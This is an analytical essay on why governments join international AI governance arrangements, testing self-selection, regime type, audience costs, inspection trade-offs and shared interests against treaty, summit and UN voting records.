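When any state can join an agreement, the host no longer chooses the members, but states still choose whether to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments mostly sign treaties that require them to do little more than they would have done anyway. If so, high compliance doesn't show that a treaty works. They proposed judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it.

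Suppose an agreement requires governments to test advanced AI models. Of 40 eligible states, 20 already plan to do so and 20 do not. Eighteen states from the first group and two from the second join, and every state then does what it had planned.

| | Test models | Do not test | Share testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 members | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| 20 non-members | 2 | 18 | 10% |

In this example, members are nine times as likely as non-members to test models, even though the agreement changed nothing. The network of safety institutes is much like this, because a country needs a public testing body to join. Britain announced its institute before the Bletchley summit and more than a year before the network's launch, and had already put £100 million into the institute's predecessor, a taskforce. The network may still improve how its members test, but the fact that they test is not evidence that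 it influenced them.

Political scientists long debated this problem in a case with far better data. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments were less likely to impose restrictions if they had accepted this obligation, and concluded that the legal commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the IMF encouraged governments to remove their restrictions before accepting the obligation, so states that signed already differed from those that did not. When she modelled the decision to sign together with later behaviour, most of the apparent effect of signing disappeared.

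Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded the same year by matching signatories with non-signatories that had been similar beforehand, and still found an effect. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can measure, which exclude a government's private intentions. The dispute is a reason for caution about AI agreements, which have far fewer years of data and no comparable record of what each government was doing before it signed.

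With self-selection, regime type might predict membership only because it predicts earlier policy. If democracies were more likely to set up testing institutes for their own reasons, they would also be more likely to join a network of such institutes, even if the other members' political systems did not influence their decision.

### A two-stage model and its limits

Comparing acceptance rates among invited states can introduce a new error while appearing to remove the effect of the host's selection. In a hypothetical group of 40 autocracies, 10 are friendly to the host and would each accept an invitation with 90 percent probability, while the other 30 would each accept with 10 percent probability. If the host invites nine of the friendly states and one of the others, about 82 percent of those invited would accept, compared with 30 percent if it invited all 40. If the host also invites every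 democracy and 75 percent of them accept, autocracies will look slightly more willing to join than democracies, even though they are much less willing overall.

The economist James Heckman developed the standard correction for this kind of problem in the 1970s. Adapted to invitations, it has two equations:

a host invites a state if a + bX + cZ + u > 0,

an invited state accepts if d + eX + v > 0.

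X stands for measured factors that affect both steps, such as regime type and wealth. Z is a factor that affects the invitation but has no direct effect on acceptance. The terms u and v cover everything unmeasured, such as private diplomatic contacts. If u and v are unrelated, acceptance among the invited states can be analysed with standard methods. If they are positively correlated, hosts tend to invite states that are more willing to join than their measured characteristics suggest.

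Z makes it possible to detect that correlation. If two invited states have the same X, but Z made an invitation almost certain for one and unlikely for the other, the unlikely one must have had something unmeasured in its favour. If unlikely invitees accept more often than near-certain ones, whatever got them invited probably also made them willing to join. The model then lowers its estimate of how willing the uninvited states would have been.

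A good Z is hard to find. One candidate is whether a state chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Hosts often invite the chair, and the position normally rotates in alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with a country's views on AI. Wealth would not work, because it affects both whether hosts want a state and whether the state wants to join. Without a credible Z, the result depends almost entirely on an untestable assumption about the distribution of u and v.

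Such a model could not be estimated for Bletchley because no state there refused, so the outcome in the second equation would not vary. Many states refused at A Coruña, but there is no public list of which ones. The model also fails for states with practically no chance of an invitation, such as North Korea, because no similar state was invited whose choice could indicate what they would have done.

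Pooling data from several summits would help if hosts published which states they invited and which declined. Publishing this would cost little money but might embarrass some of the invited governments. Until hosts do so, the most useful evidence on willingness to join will come from arrangements open to any state and from summits where governments attended but declined to sign.

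## Testing whether similar domestic institutions make joining easier

Invitations can't explain every gap in membership, since WAICO is open to any state and yet none of the UN's 30 liberal democracies is among its 37 named signatories. Another possible explanation is that governments find it easier to deal with governments that work like their own.

For democracies, the argument is that leaders face consequences at home for breaking a public commitment. Voters can remove the leader, courts can rule against the government, and opposition legislators can demand explanations. A free press makes it more likely that people will find out about a breach. Political scientists call these consequences audience costs. If other governments know that the consequences would be severe, they have more reason to believe the commitment.

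### Why a mixed pair might struggle

Audience costs could explain why democracies trust each other, but not why autocracies would cooperate with other autocracies. *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds 1999) proposed a theory that covers both. Leaders differ in how well they can commit to a future policy, survive a policy that fails, and adjust when circumstances change. Democratic leaders can commit well, but the voters and legislators who hold them to their promises also punish failure and slow policy changes. Autocrats are less able to commit but can adjust more freely.

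As an invented example, suppose a deal is worth 4 to each side if it holds. A democracy breaks the deal 10 percent of the time and an autocracy 30 percent. If its partner breaks the deal, a democracy loses 12 and an autocracy only 2.

| State deciding | Partner | Expected value of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Democracy | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 |
| Democracy | Autocracy | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 12 = −0.8 |
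| Autocracy | Autocracy | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.2 |
| Autocracy | Democracy | 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4 |

Only the pair of one democracy and one autocracy fails to agree, because the democracy refuses. The autocracy would have gained more from this deal than from one with another autocracy. If AI bodies work this way, autocracies should be applying to join democratic ones, and the members should be rejecting them. A list of rejected applicants to the GPAI would help test this.

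Leeds tested the theory on COPDAB, a databank of friendly and hostile acts between governments. As the theory predicted, two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more readily than a mixed pair.

Research on military alliances gives this idea more limited support. *Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992* (Lai and Reiter 2000) compared all pairs of states over those years. After 1945, states with similar regimes were more likely to ally, and two democracies were no more likely to do so than two autocracies. That is roughly what Leeds would predict, but the link doesn't appear before 1945, even though democratic and autocratic institutions differed then too. Common interests in the Cold War are again an obvious alternative explanation.

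### Elections as a reason to sign

*Why Democracies Cooperate More* (Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff, 2002) starts from the problem that voters can't see everything their leaders do. In its model, leaders want high tariffs because they profit from protecting industries, while the typical voter wants lower ones. Voters notice when prices rise but can't tell whether a tariff or a world market shock is the cause, so they sometimes vote out leaders who did nothing wrong.

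A trade agreement helps because the government promises lower tariffs, and if it cheats, its partners or a body such as the World Trade Organization will complain in public. If nobody complains, voters can infer that their leader is not to blame.

How much this helps a leader depends on how much elections matter. The chance of staying in office is

σφ + (1 − σ),

where φ is the chance that voters back the leader. The other term, σ, runs from 0 in a pure autocracy, where the vote changes nothing, to 1 in a pure democracy. In the model, voters always back a leader who complies with an agreement, so signing and complying raises φ to 1 and improves the leader's chance of staying by σ(1 − φ). Suppose bad luck would otherwise cost a leader the voters' support one time in five. Signing is then worth 20 percentage points in a pure democracy but only 2 points where σ is 0.1.

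Mansfield and colleagues tested this on preferential trade agreements since the Second World War. Democracies were about twice as likely as autocracies to form one, and pairs of democracies were roughly four times as likely as pairs of autocracies. Democracies' greater willingness to sign with any partner could explain the second figure without regime affinity. If each democracy is twice as willing to sign, two democracies will be 2 × 2 = 4 times as likely to reach an agreement. In the model, too, becoming more democratic makes a country more willing to sign but no more attractive to its partners.

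Leeds therefore expects the least cooperation between a democracy and an autocracy, while Mansfield and colleagues expect the least between two autocracies.

The electoral theory also depends on what leaders and voters want. Mansfield and colleagues assume that leaders want more trade protection than voters do, and they set the opposite case aside. Dai (2002), replying to an earlier paper by the same three, found in *Political Regimes and International Trade* that two democracies will not always agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy would, because the result depends on the decision makers' preferences. Preferences matter for AI agreements too. An agreement that alerts the public to violations could help a leader whose voters want strict safety rules, since they can't easily tell whether an accident came from lax oversight or bad luck. It would do little for a leader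 whose voters mainly want cheap AI services.

### Do elections make promises firmer?

Elections can also bring in leaders who did not make their country's earlier commitments. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, raise the possibility that frequent changes of leader make long-term commitments harder for democracies. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under one president and declined to endorse the Paris statement under the next. Its AI dialogue with China, begun in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the same transition, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026). But China also changed its position on military AI in those years, without a change of leader.

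According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that domestic political uncertainty, including a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

Some autocracies may be better at making credible commitments than the theory predicts. In a one-party state, senior officials may have enough power to punish a leader who breaks a promise that matters to them. *Credible Autocracies*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, finds that states run by dominant parties clash with each other about as often as democracies do. But Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions such as a ruling party constrain a dictator only if they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge the dictator. Foreign governments may find it hard to judge whether senior Chinese officials have that kind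 of power, and if they can't tell, it does little to make China's promises credible to them.

### What this predicts for AI

A leader faces audience costs only if people can tell that a promise was broken. The Bletchley Declaration is too vague for people to tell, so the institutional argument predicts little sorting by regime type in who joins declarations like it. It predicts more sorting when commitments are binding, and the most when they come with intrusive inspections.

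Democracies might respond to high audience costs by promising less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, studied alliances signed between 1815 and 2003. Alliances among democracies were more likely to require members only to consult each other in a crisis. When democracies did promise to defend each other, they were more likely to limit the promise to particular circumstances. The United States, for example, limited its military obligations under a treaty for Southeast Asia to "communist aggression", so it would not have to help Pakistan in a war against India.

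In the G7's Hiroshima process, seven rich democracies and the EU wrote a voluntary code for companies instead of a binding agreement. If democratic institutions make binding promises easy, these countries should have found it easier than most groups to make one.

The next table compares binding and non-binding AI arrangements. The gap is the higher joining rate divided by the lower, using the same eligible states as before.

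| Arrangement | Legal form | Gap | Who joined at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European convention | Treaty | 1.5 | Democracies |
| WAICO | Treaty | 4.7 | Autocracies |
| Bletchley | Declaration | 1.8 | Democracies |
| New Delhi | Declaration | 2.1 | Democracies |
| Safety institute network | Non-binding membership | 4.4 | Democracies |

The convention and WAICO are both treaties, but the convention has the smallest gap and WAICO the largest, so legal form alone explains little. The convention's gap could easily be due to chance. WAICO's is too large to be chance, but China's sponsorship may have mattered more to democracies than WAICO's status as a treaty.

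Nobody can yet test the prediction about inspections, because none of the five arrangements lets one government inspect another's AI systems. The network comes closest because its members run joint tests, and it has a large gap in membership between democracies and autocracies. But its one autocracy, Singapore, is a close security partner of the United States, which suggests that trust between members doesn't require similar institutions.

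The record also can't settle whether two autocracies cooperate least, as Mansfield and colleagues would expect, or mixed pairs do, as Leeds would expect. Across the five arrangements, two autocracies share 0.23 memberships on average and a mixed pair shares 0.29, which fits Mansfield and colleagues. A second body with exactly WAICO's members would raise those figures to about 0.34 and 0.31, which would fit Leeds instead.

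### Inspectors learn too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states avoid arms control mainly because the inspections needed to prove compliance can also expose their military vulnerabilities. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

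Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If the monitoring state has only its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. G is what a cheater gains from success compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed, k is the cost of trying, and δ is a discount for delay. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose by being found out, and the right side is its expected net gain from cheating.

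Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and there is no discount. The condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so the monitoring state must detect at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. If its spies can't detect that many, inspections might. But the inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. If no level of access is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe, no deal is possible.

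Coe and Vaynman find that governments in very different settings resisted arms inspections they saw as a threat to their security. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain and France were both democracies, but they disagreed about inspections between the world wars. France insisted on them to make sure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage.

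Regime type could affect how severe the trade-off is, even though nothing in the model depends on elections. Democracies rarely fight each other, so a democracy probably has less to fear from another democracy's inspectors. A closed state may also have more to lose from inspections than an open one, whose press and legislature have already revealed some of its secrets. Stronger sorting by regime type under intrusive inspections would therefore not prove that audience costs were the cause. It could also arise because states accept inspectors from allies and refuse them from rivals, regardless of regime type.

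*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. Large clusters of chips are easier to find than biological weapons laboratories because they need a lot of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve both commercial products and military programmes. To check the size of a run, monitors might ask for data on chips, network traffic and the training work itself. From these data they could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory trains its models.

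Better technology won't necessarily solve the problem, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues about arms control in general. Software that is better at detecting a banned training run may also be better at extracting secrets from the same data. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a government that fears leaks shares less, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Critics on the other side then demand more access, which makes the government more afraid of leaks. He suggests designing systems that separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected. Nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state's intelligence services.

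### Agencies that can work together

Governments can also have similar institutions in a more practical sense, when each has an agency that does the same job. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which governments pursue shared goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. It classes the Seoul ministers' statement as coordination. Joint testing by the American and British safety institutes was collaboration, which requires technical staff on both sides.

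Joint tests of whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons can expose sensitive national security information. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more safely cooperate on shared protocols and ways to verify agreements.

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organizations, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, research groups under the industry ministry, and Tsinghua University in Beijing, which provides CnAISDA's address and phone number. Andrew Yao, one of its leading figures and a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has warned that AI could eliminate humanity.

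CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Its leaders credibly say that the government supports it, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. A foreign institute wanting to run a joint test would probably have to work with one of the members, and might not know whether that member could speak for the government.

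Spreading AI safety work across existing organizations has little to do with regime type, since Canada, France, India and China all do it. Canada and France have seats in the safety institute network, but India and China do not. France took its seat in November 2024, two months before it announced its institute, so it did not need a finished agency to join. V-Dem's regime classes separate the two members from the two non-members perfectly, but so do military alliances with the United States. It is also unclear whether India or China ever asked to join.

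A matching agency is of limited use if it has no power. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who can test advanced models have little authority over them and those with authority often can't test them. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the companies take part voluntarily and the centre can't block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head after four days. The National Security Agency, the White House cyber office and the Department of Energy each handle part of the problem, and in mid-2026 none was clearly in charge.

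China's cyberspace regulator controls which generative AI services may operate, and its industry ministry sets technical standards. The foreign ministry represents China in talks but has no power over either body or over the army. Despite its democratic institutions, the United States therefore has no clearer counterpart for joint work than China does. For an agreement between them, each government would have to decide who can both test a model and act on the result.

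### Narrow bodies and broad ones

If democracies are better at making and accepting binding promises, organizations with more democratic members should have stronger independent powers. Tallberg and Vikberg tested this using data on 40 organizations from 1950 to 2019. They measured how much authority members gave to independent bodies such as courts, how far they used majority voting, and how much access they gave outside groups. Across all 40 organizations together, none of the three was clearly related to how democratic the members were.

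Members' average democracy score was related to an organization's design only when general-purpose organizations, which can take up almost any issue, were analyzed separately from task-specific ones. In the general-purpose group, a rise of 0.1 in that score went with a rise of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 index of majority voting, roughly the step from unanimity to a supermajority in drafting and approving a budget. Access for outside groups also rose, while the result for independent bodies was less certain. The task-specific group showed no clear relationship between democracy and any of the three. For example, the members of the International Labour Organization became much more democratic in the 1980s and 1990s, but its design hardly changed.

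Tallberg and Vikberg argue that autocrats fear how an open-ended organization might expand. Its members, by majority vote, or an independent secretariat could extend its work to human rights or election monitoring, which might threaten autocrats' hold on power. A treaty limited to one task carries less of that risk.

A body that only checked large training runs would be task-specific, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The European convention is closer to what autocrats fear, because it requires its parties to protect democratic institutions from AI. Governments that want autocracies to accept strong inspection powers would probably do better to limit the body, in its founding treaty, to a short list of tasks that is hard to extend.

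## Testing whether shared interests explain the pattern better than regime type

Governments with different institutions can agree if they want the same thing. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

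| Group | Voted against |
|---|---|
| Democracies | 5 of 85 (6%) |
| Autocracies | 4 of 87 (5%) |
| States with nuclear weapons | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All other UN members | 3 of 184 (2%) |

Whether a state had nuclear weapons would have been a much better guide to which states were opponents than its regime type, which would have been almost no help. The abstentions might show a wider gap between regime types, but a more obvious explanation than elections would be that many democracies rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

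### Common interests or common institutions

Political scientists developed the shared-interests view while arguing about why democracies rarely fight each other. Farber and Gowa (1997), in *Common interests or common polities?*, found that violent disputes between democracies were relatively rare only during the Cold War. Before the First World War, regime type had no clear link to war, and pairs of democracies were slightly more likely than other pairs to have minor military disputes. Farber and Gowa concluded that common interests, which had changed between the two periods, were the better explanation.

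An earlier version, *Common Interests or Common Polities?* (1995), used alliances as the sign of common interests. Changes in alliances matched changes in disputes in two of the three periods it covered. Alliances are an imperfect sign, though, because two states can fear the same enemy and agree on little else.

States' shared interests may come from their economies. Mousseau (2003) found that democracies with market economies tended to vote together in the UN, but other democracies did not. If that is right, a rich and a poor democracy may have less in common than we would expect from their regime type.

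There is some sign in AI policy that shared interests shape states' positions across regime types. *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) reports a study by Cambridge researchers of 327 documents from four forums that have both democracies and autocracies as members. The G20 and the forum for Asia-Pacific economies wanted data to flow freely across borders. The African Union and the Southeast Asian forum wanted more national control, to help their members build their own AI industries. The researchers attribute the split to the members' economic positions.

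### Reading preferences from UN votes

Nobody can observe what a government wants, so researchers usually infer it from votes in the UN General Assembly. The simplest measure is how often two states vote the same way, but a drop in agreement doesn't show which state changed.

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, deal with this by giving each state an ideal point, a position on a single line, for each period. In simplified form, a state's support for a resolution is

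support = βθ + chance,

where θ is the state's ideal point and β describes how strongly, and in which direction, the resolution divides states along the line. The state votes yes if its support is above an upper cut-off, no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between.

The General Assembly votes repeatedly on some resolutions with identical wording. The model keeps β and the cut-offs fixed across these votes, so a change in a state's vote is evidence that the state's ideal point has moved. The distance between two ideal points then measures how far apart two governments are.

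The line mainly captures states' attitudes to the US-led international order, which makes it useful for studying which states join American or Chinese projects. But states' ideal points on the line also correlate strongly with measures of liberalism, so they overlap a good deal with regime type. This overlap makes the two explanations harder to separate.

Ideal points reveal much less about AI. A government might agree with the United States on disarmament or self-determination, which the General Assembly often votes on, but disagree about whether to restrict AI models. Voting records also leave out the roughly two-thirds of Assembly resolutions that pass without a vote, according to *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (Mesquita, Martins and Seabra, 2022). One of these was the August 2025 resolution that created the UN's AI panel, which passed by consensus,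 according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2025). Six months later the United States strongly objected to the panel, so the consensus had hidden a serious disagreement.

Measuring voting distance on a narrower set of subjects would help. *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (Voelsen, Bochtler and Majewski, 2025) sorts resolutions since the mid-1990s by issue, so a researcher could use only those on technology or arms control. However, a handful of votes gives a much noisier estimate than hundreds.

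### A regression to run

To compare the explanations, one could estimate this equation for the states eligible to join a given arrangement:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b₁D + b₂W + b₃C + b₄A + b₅V.

p is the chance that a state joins, and p/(1 − p) is the odds. D is 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy, W is the logarithm of income per person, and C is AI capacity. A is 1 if the state has a defence treaty with the sponsor, and V is the distance between the state's ideal point and the sponsor's. If regime type matters for reasons other than these variables, b₁, the coefficient on D, should stay well away from zero. If shared interests explain the pattern, b₁ should shrink and b₅, the coefficient on V, should be negative, because states further from the sponsor would be less likely to join.

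Pooling the arrangements to estimate a single b₁ would be a mistake. At New Delhi, 60 democracies joined and 25 did not, so their odds of joining were 2.4, while the odds for autocracies were 29/58, or 0.5. With no other factors in the equation, b₁ is log(2.4/0.5), or about 1.6. For WAICO it is about −1.9. The two average close to zero, which would suggest that regime type made no difference when it made a large difference both times, in opposite directions.

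Several of the variables also need care:

- **Alliances.** China's only treaty ally is North Korea, which is not among WAICO's named signatories, and India avoids formal alliances. A defence treaty with the United States would be a more useful measure for both.
- **AI capacity.** The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) counted 734 AI policy initiatives and found that 74 percent came from high-income countries. The factor most closely related to a country's number of initiatives was the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index. But one of that index's four parts is a country's legal framework, which is close to what democracy indices measure. Its score for digital infrastructure alone would be safer.
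- **Small numbers.** A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten joiners, and ten non-joiners, for each factor in the equation. WAICO has 35 signatories that V-Dem classifies, or seven for each of the five factors. And because no liberal democracy signed, a version with all four regime classes would have no finite estimate for that class without a statistical correction.

### Wealth and preferences need different treatment

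Adding more controls doesn't always bring an estimate closer to the truth. Suppose 100 democracies and 100 autocracies decide whether to join an agreement.

| | Democracies that join | Autocracies that join |
|---|---|---|
| Rich states | 49 of 70 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Poor states | 9 of 30 (30%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| All states | 58 of 100 (58%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Democracies are 26 percentage points more likely than autocracies to join, but only 10 points more likely among states of similar wealth. If wealth makes states both more democratic and more willing to join, then it accounts for the other 16 points, and the estimate should control for it. In that case, a poor autocracy that held free elections and stayed poor would become 10 points more likely to join.

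The rows labeled "rich" and "poor" could instead be labeled "wants strict AI rules" and "does not want strict AI rules", with every number unchanged. If elections are what make governments want strict rules, because voters demand them, then an autocracy that became a democracy would be 26 points more likely to join, 10 directly and 16 because its preferences would change. Controlling for preferences would remove those 16 points even though they are part of the real effect.

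A regression can't establish whether a control comes before regime type or results from it, because the two cases look identical in the data. Preferences are harder to classify than other controls. They could result from regime type, but they could also come before it, as when a government democratizes because it wants close ties with Europe.

It therefore makes sense to run the equation with and without V. Leaving V out gives a better estimate of the total effect of regime type, provided the other controls are adequate, while including it estimates the effect that remains among governments with similar voting records. The second estimate can also be biased if something unmeasured, such as American pressure, affects both how a state votes and what it joins.

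Scholars of war have already debated this question. Erik Gartzke found that similar UN voting explained much of the peace between democracies. John Oneal and Bruce Russett replied that democracy shapes how states vote, and showed that democracy, trade and other factors accounted for 42 percent of the variation in voting similarity. Gartzke defended his finding in *Preferences and the Democratic Peace* (2000).

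Gartzke reran other researchers' analysis on about 18,000 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1950 to 1985. The table gives his estimates of how military disputes change with the democracy score of the less democratic state in a pair. A more negative estimate means that disputes fall more as that score rises.

| What the model includes about UN votes | Estimate for democracy | Distinguishable from zero? |
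|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.045 | Yes |
| Voting similarity | −0.021 | No |
| Only the part of voting similarity that democracy and the other factors don't explain | −0.041 | Yes |

Adding voting similarity to the model removes more than half of the estimated effect of democracy, but most of the lost effect returns when the model leaves out the part that democracy and voting similarity have in common. Voting similarity predicts peace strongly either way, so Gartzke makes a good case that preferences matter in their own right. He also found that much the same factors predicted democracy about as well as they predicted voting similarity. The reasoning by which Oneal and Russett could credit democracy with the effect of preferences could therefore also be used to credit wealth with the effect of democracy. These results don't settle how much democracy matters in total, and a study of AI agreements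 that used the same kind of data would be open to the same dispute.

### The closest test on AI

Surasky's *Politics, Technology, and Trade* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. He tried to predict which of the 193 UN members engaged with two General Assembly resolutions, the American one on safe and trustworthy AI and one on military AI. A state scored 1 for presenting a draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it, 0.25 for adding its name at adoption and 0 for doing none of these. He then separated the more engaged states, which scored at least 0.5, from the rest.

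His first model was a decision tree, which sorts states through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a state's digitalization score is above some level. It classified 77.6 percent of states correctly. A random forest, which combines the answers of many trees, classified 74.1 percent correctly. Its five most useful predictors were digitalization, e-government, democracy, the rule of law and AI readiness, with digitalization first. Trade ties and membership of groups such as the G20 and BRICS mattered less. A tree that used only trade with the United States, China and the EU classified 62 percent of states correctly.

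This is limited evidence for regime type over shared interests, because trade and bloc membership are indirect signs of what a government wants, and Surasky did not include voting distance or any other direct measure of preferences.

His choice of outcome also biases the test toward regime type. Democracies led both of the resolutions he used, with the United States presenting one and the Netherlands and South Korea leading the other. He left out China's resolution on building AI capacity, which had more co-sponsors than the American one. Adding it might well have weakened democracy as a predictor, just as adding WAICO to a list of AI agreements narrows the gap in memberships.

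Co-sponsorship is a doubtful measure of interest. Mesquita and colleagues found that it depends heavily on a state's UN bloc and that small delegations struggle to keep up with drafts. Over ten years, the average member sponsored about 875 drafts and the United States 575, slightly fewer than Liechtenstein. A government with three diplomats in New York may add its name late because nobody had time to read the draft, and Surasky's split would group it with governments that never signed.

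His predictors are also closely related. Countries with good digital services tend to have good e-government, high AI readiness and strong courts, and they tend to be rich. When two predictors carry nearly the same information, a tree may use only one, and a forest divides the credit between them. He doesn't list income as a predictor, so digitalization and democracy may both partly reflect it. Surasky concludes that domestic capacity separates the engaged states from the rest, but he also writes that participation has more to do with governance and democratic strength than with technical matters, and we can't tell from his rankings which is right.

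Finally, he doesn't say how accurate a simple guess would have been. If 70 percent of states were in one group, guessing that group for every state would be right 70 percent of the time. The next table shows what share of the errors from this kind of guessing each model would avoid.

| States in the larger group | Decision tree | Random forest | Trade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 48% | 24% |
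| 60% | 44% | 35% | 5% |
| 70% | 25% | 14% | Worse than guessing |

These percentages probably also come from a small number of states. They match 45, 43 and 36 correct predictions out of 58, which is about 30 percent of the 193 UN member states, a common share to set aside for testing a model. If the models were tested on 58 states, the decision tree classified only two more correctly than the random forest, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 86 percent. Surasky's results are decent evidence that capable, well-governed states engage more with AI resolutions sponsored by democracies, but weak evidence that democracy is the reason.

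### Regime type can change how much interests matter

An interest may affect a democracy more than an autocracy, so shared interests and regime type need not be competing explanations. Tarlea and Weiler (2025), in *What Drives International Cooperation?*, studied the Doha Round, the failed World Trade Organization talks that began in 2001. They used 1,567 documents to count how often each pair of members submitted a joint proposal or statement in a given year.

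| Pair | Chance of cooperating at very low trade | At the highest trade |
|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | About 15% | Almost 80% |
| One of each | About 15% | Almost 50% |
| Two autocracies | About 20% | No clear change |

When two countries traded little, regime type made no clear difference to how much they cooperated. Democracies cooperated more only when they traded heavily with the other country, whether it was a democracy or an autocracy. Tarlea and Weiler suggest this is because exporters find it easier to lobby a democratic government. Among pairs that traded heavily, two autocracies cooperated least. This fits the electoral theory of Mansfield and colleagues better than Leeds's expectation that a democracy paired with an autocracy would do so.

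The result for autocracies is less certain than it looks in the table. Ninety percent of autocratic pairs traded less than $150 million a year, while the 90th percentile for democratic pairs was over $1.3 billion, so there is little evidence of what autocratic pairs do when trade is high. Tarlea and Weiler also treat a joint document as a sign of similar preferences, so they can't test whether similar preferences lead to cooperation.

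A test of AI agreements should therefore let the effect of interests differ by regime, by adding a term such as D × V to the equation. If the trade result carries over, two democracies whose companies sell AI services to each other would favor common testing rules much more strongly than two democracies with no AI industry.

Regime type may also affect what the public thinks of AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the EIU's democracy scores. People in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less. Average acceptance was 0.13 lower for each extra point on the EIU's ten-point scale, or 0.05 lower after controls for income, education, age and knowledge of AI. With those controls, the link with acceptance was still distinguishable from zero, but the link with trust was not. Democracy scores from 2017, before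 the AI boom, gave similar results, so the pattern probably isn't just due to AI changing politics.

Evidence like this would make preferences part of the effect of regime type. If democratic publics are warier of AI and their governments listen to them, those governments should want stricter rules. Both steps are uncertain. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their results are correlations from only 47 countries. A person who distrusts AI may also want national rules but have no opinion about treaties. The American government's recent choices show that a democracy's policy can change greatly in a short time.

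### One country under two presidents

Comparing the United States with itself holds constant its wealth, its location and, roughly, its lead in AI.

| Date | American choice | President |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Supported the Bletchley Declaration | Biden |
| March 2024 | Sponsored the UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Biden |
| Late 2024 | Convened the safety institute network; voted for a UN resolution on military AI | Biden |
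| February 2025 | Declined to endorse the Paris statement | Trump |
| Late 2025 | Voted against three UN resolutions on military uses of AI | Trump |
| February 2026 | Voted against appointing the UN's AI panel; endorsed the New Delhi declaration; did not endorse the A Coruña text | Trump |
| November 2026 | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | Trump |

A state's change of position between summits could reflect differences in the texts. The votes on military AI are a closer comparison. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a resolution in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. The later text also set up a three-day meeting of governments, and the American delegation objected that it might lead to a global system of central control over a critical technology. The final vote was 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North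 Korea and Russia also opposed.

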